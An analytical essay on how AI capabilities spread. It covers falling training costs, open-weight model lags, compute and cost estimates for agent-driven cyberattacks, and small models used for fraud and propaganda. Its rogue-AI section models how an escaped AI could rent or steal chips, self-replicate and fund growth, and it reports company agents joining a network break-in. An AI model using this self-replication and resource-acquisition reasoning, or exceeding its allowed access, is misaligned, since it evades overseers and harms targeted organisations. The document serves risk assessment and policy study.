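*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) combines the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms into one measure, compute efficiency, which relates spending on training compute to the resulting model's performance. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 3.7-fold a year.

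### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model's simplest form, performance rises with E × I, where I is spending on training compute and E is compute efficiency. When E doubles, half the money buys the same performance, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better AI model.

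Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and is the first to reach some ability. If E rises tenfold a year, a firm with $10 million can train an equally capable model two years later, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can do it after five years. By then, $1 billion buys what would have cost $100 trillion at the start, so if the company still spends that much, it remains two years ahead of the firm and five years ahead of the hobbyist.

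Dangerous abilities should spread in the same way. If models can break into well-defended networks once they reach a certain level of performance, the owners of the largest clusters will train such a model first, and for a time nobody else will be able to. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". They warn that developers may miss an ability in testing and learn of it only after many people have the model, which would leave no time to prepare.

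Some dangerous abilities may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or about four minutes on 1,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but name protein tools as a possible exception. Smaller developers can also catch up when the leader has little left to improve. Once face recognition makes very few errors, for example, extra compute adds little practical value.

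The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that all developers get the same improvements in efficiency. Both assumptions make the wait look shorter for small developers than it is. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs grow that fast and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a cluster of fixed size takes eight months longer to match each year's best model than it took to match the previous year's. But the model also assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves, which makes the wait look much longer than it usually is.

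### Fitting a frontier run onto 1,000 chips

Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s delivers about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, so the compute needed must fall about 146-fold before the cluster can do the same job. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln 146}{\ln g}$$

An owner who can keep the cluster running for nine months needs only a 54-fold fall.

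| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait for a 100-day run | Wait for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |

These rates cover most of the range of estimates for software progress. If we count from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the 100-day run becomes possible in early 2030 at the slowest rate, spring 2028 at the middle rate and autumn 2026 at the fastest.

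Better chips would shorten the wait. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so an owner who replaced the cluster at constant cost would wait about 3.5 years instead of 4.5. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, which gives a wait of 3.6 years. Kembery adds that frontier models may speed up this fall by helping researchers find more efficient algorithms, so larger clusters could indirectly make small ones more dangerous.

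One model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, seems to have beaten all these forecasts. It came out in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could deliver in about 170 days. It scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, slightly more than Grok 4's 147.4.

Matching Grok 4 with 86 times less compute in that time would imply progress of about 3,000-fold a year, far above any serious estimate. Grok 4's developer probably used its compute poorly. GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Qwen model from the same month as Grok 4 scored 145.8 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch also labels its compute figure for Grok 4 "speculative", so the true ratio could be much smaller. The waits in the table are therefore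 best read as the time needed to match a run of that size whose developer used the compute well, which is harder than matching Grok 4's scores was.

### Downloads, theft and distillation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a person with one server can use a model that Moonshot or Zhipu trained on thousands of chips. Frontier abilities therefore reach small computers when the best-equipped company willing to publish its weights catches up with the frontier. That takes months, because such companies are far closer to the frontier than the owner of 1,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues describe the spread of an ability through published weights as immediate and irreversible.

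Theft could be faster still, since the thief gets the frontier model itself, perhaps before its release. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. A real theft would probably take longer, because a developer can limit and monitor outgoing traffic. The timing of a theft depends on the developer's security rather than on falling training costs.

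Distillation can also shorten the wait to months. DeepSeek released distilled versions of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached the same score at its highest setting four months earlier. By May, DeepSeek had a distilled model with 8 billion parameters that scored 61%.

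### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it outscored the other model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

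By this measure, open-weight models were four months behind on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The 5% rule is lenient, so it makes the lag look short. If the open-weight model's own score had to be higher, the lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month figure.

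The most detailed comparison for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

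AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. In its tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

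Others have measured the lag with different tests. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates a model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and looks for the first closed model that reached the same score as an open one. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks and the time people need to complete them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two newer results, one based on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

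| Source | What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available each day | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| The Decoder | Hacking | Several | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
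| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | Several | About 7 |

The results agree fairly well, though many of them concern the same model. Even a lag of a few months can leave a considerable gap in ability. In the Lyptus study, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a lag of 5.7 months means that open-weight models can complete tasks only about half as long.

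### On a single graphics card

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI made a separate estimate for models that fit on one graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500.

The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Its 32 gigabytes equal about 29.8 gibibytes, a slightly larger unit. Epoch set aside 6.6 gibibytes for the data the model stores while processing 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 for other software. If each parameter is compressed to about half a byte, the remaining memory holds about 40 billion parameters.

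Epoch fitted one trend line to the best models under this limit and another to the best models of any size, then measured the average time between them. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On LM Arena, however, the small models improved faster than the frontier models, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

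Long tasks limit the card to smaller models. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer, and keeping track of that text takes about 15 gibibytes of memory. By the same arithmetic, that leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Agents often work with far more text than this, so a single card lags further behind in agent work than in answering exam questions. Epoch's figures are also more than a year old, and frontier models have improved quickly since.

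### What test scores miss

Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on unpublished tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. CAISI found a much larger gap on its own unpublished test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On CAISI's test, which involves rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Part of the difference could come from the tasks, since rewriting a whole program is harder than fixing one fault. But the result contradicts Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.2 is better at coding than Opus 4.7, because GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

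These studies also measure the lag from a model's release, but companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves for months. Someone who steals an unreleased model therefore gains a longer head start than any of these studies measure.

On the other hand, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its simulated networks also have no defenders, which makes attacks look easier for every model. Results also depend on how much inference compute the tester allows. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens lengthened the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. An attacker with an older model and many chips could therefore make up part of the lag.

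All these studies measure how long open-weight models took to match an earlier frontier, which doesn't establish how long they will take to match the present one. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

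### What is a lag of a few months worth?

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model for misuse, and users can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

By the time an ability spreads, it is often also cheap to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score falls rapidly each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning and software engineering, as it does in mathematics. On hacking tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro would have cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices.

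Defenders appear to be using the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after the arrival of Claude Mythos. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update. In such cases attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw, so sending out updates quickly is more useful than a lead of several months in finding flaws.

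People who work with open-weight models disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

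A lead also protects against some harms more than others. Pilz and colleagues expect even a small advantage to matter in contests such as share trading or lawsuits, so an old model loses much of its value once the other side has a better one. This partly applies to hacking, because a defender with a newer model may fix the security flaws that an older one can find. Other harms need only a fixed level of ability. A model that can design a toxic agent remains dangerous however good the leader's model becomes, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very good protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to make.

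They are also doubtful about using advanced models for defence if those models are hard to control. A company that recognised the danger might refuse to deploy such a model, but training would keep getting cheaper, and eventually someone less careful could afford to build one.

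## How much computing power does a dangerous agent need to run?

Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, but one copy of the finished model can run on a single server. What agents can do on that server depends on how many it can support and how long each can work. Those numbers matter most for cyberattacks that people carry out with agents and for AI systems that escape human control and have to find their own hardware.

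### How many agents fit on a server?

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips. If a model has N parameters and stores each in b bits, the weights take up M bytes:

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory in total. At 8 bits per parameter the same model needs two servers, and at 16 bits it needs four. Rounding parameters to 4 bits can reduce accuracy somewhat, but it is a practical format for large models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which also has about a trillion parameters, takes up about 595 gigabytes because Moonshot stores only the experts at 4 bits and keeps the rest at 16. It would still fit on the server, with about 45 gigabytes left over.

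All the agents on a server share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own memory because the model stores some numbers for every token the agent has read or written. If one server runs 50 agents, which is an assumed figure and not a measured one, each agent has 2.8 gigabytes. At that rate, 30,000 agents would need 600 servers, or 4,800 chips. That is less than a twentieth of the 108,000 H100s that a developer would need to run for nine months to train GPT-6 Astra.

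The figure of 50 may be too high for agents that work with a lot of text. DeepSeek's V3 stores 576 numbers for each token in each of its 61 layers, which is about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes a number. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), each agent's text could grow to 130,000 tokens before software replaced the older part with a summary. At V3's rate, that much text takes 9.1 gigabytes, so the spare memory holds only 15 such agents. In practice a server could handle more, because most agents are below the maximum at any moment and the server can move an agent's text to cheaper memory while the agent waits for a program to finish.

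The chips' arithmetic speed sets another limit. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours in recent AISI tests, or about 1,300 tokens a second. Eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the trillion-parameter model used 37 billion parameters for each token, as V3 does, the server could process about 43,000 tokens a second, enough for 32 agents at that pace.

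This is only a rough estimate. Chips usually run far below 40% of their peak when they write text, which would lower the number. But AISI's token counts normally include everything an agent reads, and agents reread much of the same text at every step. A server can reuse its stored results for that text, which would raise the number. OpenAI has not published the size of its Astra models, so the calculation describes a hypothetical model working at their pace.

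The table gives the hardware needed to run 30,000 agents under each figure. The rent is based on $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used for its H800s. Rents have risen since then.

| Agents per server | Basis | Servers | H100s | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Assumption | 600 | 4,800 | $84 million |
| 32 | Arithmetic speed | 938 | 7,500 | $131 million |
| 15 | Memory, at 130,000 tokens each | 2,000 | 16,000 | $280 million |

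All three are large installations, but a company or a state could afford any of them. Limits designed around training runs still allow many agents to run. Under the American rule on remote access, a foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies up to 757 H100s before its supplier needs a licence. That is enough for 94 full servers, which could run between 1,400 and 4,700 agents.

### How success depends on the model and the tokens

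"The Last Ones" is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure this was an improvement. But the later version also solved "Cooling Tower", a network with industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved that network before.

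The computing power an agent needs depends on how many tokens it uses as well as on which model it runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* says that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when the best models were still making progress.

AISI found a regular pattern in its shorter hacking tasks, which test one skill at a time. Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

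$$S(T) \approx S(T_0) + k \log_2 \frac{T}{T_0}$$

Here S(T) is the success rate with a budget of T tokens, T₀ is a smaller budget, and k is the gain from each doubling. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller one, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

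Extra tokens also let agents finish longer tasks. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take a person about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so a test with a small budget understates both what the newest models can do and how fast models are improving.

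AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to time, or slightly more slowly. The Last Ones fits this trend fairly well, at about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour task would take 60 million tokens, but AISI's rule of thumb is that an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. The number of tokens needed for a very long attack is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

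Even the higher figure requires little hardware. At 43,000 tokens a second, one server would process a billion tokens in about six and a half hours, and renting it for that time would cost roughly $100.

Prices are low too. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. A 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, while AISI puts the price at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these four models finished The Last Ones in AISI's published results, so these prices are for partial attacks. Cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work, is a better comparison.

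### A harder network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a network called Zero Energy, which has much stronger security than the older networks and none of the weaknesses that designers had planted in them. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

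AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive; its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

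The change of model seems to have mattered more than any plausible change in spending. An attacker can make up for a weaker model by spending more on inference, but the extra spending required is large. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to do equally well. At that rate, a $168 attack would cost about $4,200 with a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and roughly $100,000 with one trained with a hundredth.

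Those sums would still be worth paying for some targets, but they probably make weak models seem more capable than they are. MIRI finds that extra tokens stop helping after a point, and that larger models make better use of them on long, difficult tasks. Running many weak agents in parallel is also a poor substitute for a larger model. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget between separate attempts helped most with questions that a model answers directly, and least with tasks in which each step changes the agent's environment, as in a network attack.

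The Zero Energy results also need some caution when applied to real companies. The network was small, with none of the cloud services that most organisations use, and it had automatic protection but no security staff to respond. AISI had switched off one standard Windows defence for technical reasons, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than intended. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but called the result a significant step up. According to Engadget, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, because they behaved in ways it had not seen before.

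Hardware is a minor obstacle to such attacks. At 32 agents per server, about 250 H100s could run attacks on a thousand networks at once. Getting a good enough model is harder. OpenAI has not released Astra's weights, and AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking turned off. An attacker would have to get around those safeguards, steal the weights or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. On AISI's earlier tests, that wait was four to seven months.

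### What would a rogue AI run on?

A criminal group can pay for its agents' servers, but a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside anyone's control, would have to obtain servers itself. It would also need a copy of its weights and a way to keep running when somebody shuts a server down.

AISI built *RepliBench* to test these abilities. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining money and compute, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, starting new copies on other machines, and keeping them running for a long time. The first five models tested could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing companies' identity checks for new customers and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

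According to AISI, the best models as of the third quarter of 2025 were still better at obtaining money and compute than at the later steps. More than a year has passed, and the Zero Energy results suggest that models have since become much better at breaking into computers. That skill would help a rogue AI steal weights or computing power, but it would be less useful for passing an identity check or keeping an operation hidden for months.

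The tests also have limits that better scores would not remove. AISI tests each skill separately in a closed environment and, where possible, simulates outside services such as payment companies. A model that passed every task might still fail to combine the skills while people were trying to stop it, and a model that could copy itself might never try to.

METR examined the same threat in 2024, under the name "rogue replication", and found no decisive barrier to it happening at a large scale. It estimated that rogue agents with 5% of the market for one type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR thought the agents could probably rent or buy data-centre chips through front companies. It also pointed to gaming graphics cards, which it estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference.

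At $2 an hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year. Under the 50-agent assumption, they could run about 36,000 agents. Gaming cards are a less plausible source of hardware for the most capable models. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights would need at least 16 of the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090s, with fast links between them. Cards in separate homes could each run a smaller model, but running a large one together over ordinary internet connections would be extremely slow.

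An AI that stays inside its developer's data centre does not need to find hardware. In July 2026, by METR's count, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running for a test on its own computing resources took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. At 50 agents per server, 700 agents need only 14 servers. A large developer has far more than that in use at any moment, so a chip shortage would not prevent such a case. Whether anyone notices depends on how closely the developer watches its own agents.

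### Would a shortage of chips hold it back?

Hardware could constrain a rogue AI outside the data centre. People who expect this point out that developers, governments and security companies have vastly more chips and can use them to run their own agents. A rogue operation also becomes easier to find as it grows. It might be hard to stop an AI from earning money through crime, but it should be easier to stop it from spending that money on computing power, because relatively few companies rent out advanced chips in large numbers and they can check who their customers are.

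The usual reply is that a few capable copies could earn or steal enough to get more. The rent suggests that starting small would be cheap. One server of eight H100s costs $16 an hour, or 32 cents an hour for each of 50 agents. Suppose that each agent earns w dollars an hour after its other expenses, and that the system spends everything it earns on servers for the following month. The number of servers is then multiplied by w/0.32 every month, so the time in months to grow from one server to 600 is

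$$t = \frac{\ln 600}{\ln (w/0.32)}$$

At $1 an hour, growing to 30,000 agents takes less than six months. At 40 cents it takes more than two years, and at 32 cents the population never grows.

So the reply works only if a rogue agent can keep earning clearly more than it costs to run. Honest work may not pay that well for long, because anyone can rent the same chips and run an open-weight model on them, and competition between such agents should push the price of their work down towards the cost of the chips. A rogue AI that was better than any model on the market could charge more, but only until developers released something as good. Fraud and extortion might pay much more, but they also create victims and attract investigators, and the formula leaves out the servers that the system would lose when somebody traced them.

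An AI could avoid paying rent by stealing computing power. It would not need much of the world's supply, since 4,800 H100s are about 0.3% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But these chips are expensive, so their owners have reason to watch how they are used, especially when computing power is as scarce as it was in late 2026. An AI might hide on a few stolen servers for a long time, but hiding on 600 would be much harder. Spreading the agents over many sites would mean breaking into each one and staying unnoticed there.

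A rogue AI would also struggle to keep up with newer models. If it stopped all 30,000 agents and used their 4,800 H100s for training, it could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than GPT-4's estimated training compute. It could instead download a better open-weight model, but that model might not share its aims. Meanwhile, developers with large clusters would keep improving the models that defenders use.

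The need for chips therefore seems to limit how large a rogue population could grow more than whether one could survive. It would seriously handicap an AI trying to compete with a leading laboratory, which could run far more agents and train better ones. It offers much less protection against a small group of agents on a server or two. At the prices AISI paid, a year's rent for one server would cover more than 800 attacks like the one on Zero Energy.

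## Which fraud, propaganda and biological threats need only small models?

Fraud and propaganda can work with much weaker models than hacking can, because they depend on an email, a picture or a voice that somebody believes. Breaking into a well-defended network takes one of the best models in the world. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much computing power such frauds and propaganda use. Puri counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a gaming graphics card once compressed.

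To measure how fast models are shrinking, Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, using results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, he listed the models that had passed a given average and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. At an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year, which probably ended around May 2025, when the web pages he cites were last accessed. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so 35% is a middling score even among open-weight models.

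Puri warns that a high score on public tests doesn't prove that a model is useful. His figure is also for model size, and small models can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as it used for the 405-billion-parameter version. By the 6ND rule, training took 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 22 days on 1,000 H100s. Fraudsters can skip the training because Meta has published the model.

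### Old campaigns on old chips

Puri then estimated how much compute AI would need to produce the same material as documented campaigns. One is a 2015 fraud against Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, which lost more than $46 million after attackers posed as employees and asked colleagues to wire money. Another is a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted roughly 65,000 divisive messages about the Brexit referendum. The third is DeepNude, a 2019 program that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, which criminals use for blackmail. The last is a phone call in a cloned voice, for which software has to interpret the victim's words, write a reply and speak it within a second or two.

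He ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2017, and measured the arithmetic and memory traffic each piece of content needed. Adding up the pieces gave a budget for the whole campaign. For text, the arithmetic is roughly

$$F \approx 2N \times m \times t$$

where N is the number of parameters, m the number of messages and t the number of tokens in each. The table applies this to Puri's ranges for the two text campaigns, with models of 2 to 30 billion parameters.

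| Campaign | Messages | Tokens per message | Total FLOP | Time on one H100 at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2,500–25,000 | 100–500 | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3 seconds to 32 minutes |
| Twitter botnet | 50,000–100,000 | 50–100 | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 25 seconds to 25 minutes |

Even at a tenth of that speed, one H100 would finish either campaign in under six hours.

Puri's own ranges are wider. He simulated many random combinations of campaign size and model size, then raised the upper bounds tenfold to allow for extra work, such as researching the victims. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop processor can still handle much of each range. Ten V100s provide more compute than any of the upper bounds requires, and Puri puts the price of such a cluster on eBay at thousands of dollars.

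The voice-cloning budget covers only one conversation at a time. A gang would need more hardware to hold a thousand calls at once, although one chip can serve several callers and the gang could also call people one after another. The budgets for the other three campaigns cover the full scale of the originals.

Producing the material was only part of the work in these campaigns. The attackers defrauded Ubiquiti years before modern language models were available, and Puri's simulation assumes that its attackers already control the company email accounts they write from. The Twitter campaign needed 13,000 accounts. Puri says it is thought to have influenced the referendum, but the number of posts doesn't show how many votes they changed.

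There is good evidence that small models can fool people with pictures and sound. In one experiment Puri cites, people identified fake faces from a model with fewer than a billion parameters about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In another, listeners did about as well with synthetic speech, some of it from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. The evidence for text is less direct. Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and Puri notes that several small open-weight models have since overtaken it in a public ranking of chatbots. He accepts that nobody has fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out the campaigns he simulated.

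Crime statistics don't show how large a model fraud requires. The FBI recorded losses of $2.9 billion from fraudulent business emails in 2023, and the security company SlashNext reported that phishing had increased more than twelvefold in about a year. But reports of such attacks rarely identify the model, and many of the attackers may not have used one.

Puri also compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that each takes more compute than any of the campaigns, but his figures show that some of these uses overlap with the campaigns. Training a system that recommends advertisements takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is more than either text campaign in the table. Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, which overlaps with both. He estimates that a day of transcription at a call centre with 20 staff takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, less than the smallest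 phishing campaign. His figure for screening a company's email assumes 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens get 10 million. With the right number, screening takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, well within the range for phishing. This overlap is already a problem for any law that tries to separate legitimate from criminal uses by compute.

### Does a larger model change more minds?

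The quality of the writing might matter more in propaganda than the quantity, because a botnet can post 65,000 messages without persuading anyone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues for *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024). They recruited 25,982 people, showed some of them a message by a model or a person, and asked everyone how much they agreed with a position on one of the issues.

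A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points on the fitted line, but the gains seemed to stop among the largest models. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters persuaded people about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the frontier models of early 2024. Larger models seemed to persuade better because they wrote more coherently and stayed on topic more. Size no longer predicted persuasion once these two factors were accounted for. The frontier models already had perfect scores for coherence.

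Puri cites the published version of this work as evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model persuaded people better than human writers did. In the 2024 version, no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones, and the small models' messages were about as persuasive as those.

A conversation persuades people more than a single message does, and it also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a message it had written. Across all the models, the change in persuasive effect, ΔP, grew with the logarithm of training compute:

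$$\Delta P = 1.59 \log_{10}\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

C₁ and C₂ are the training compute of the smaller and larger model, and ΔP is in percentage points. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore adds about 3.2 points. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 26 times GPT-4o's, which would add 2.3 points if the trend has continued.

Later training can make a bigger difference than that. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The newer one also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although the researchers believe both are considerably larger. Even telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

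Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only 0.4 points more persuasive. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked the best. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way.

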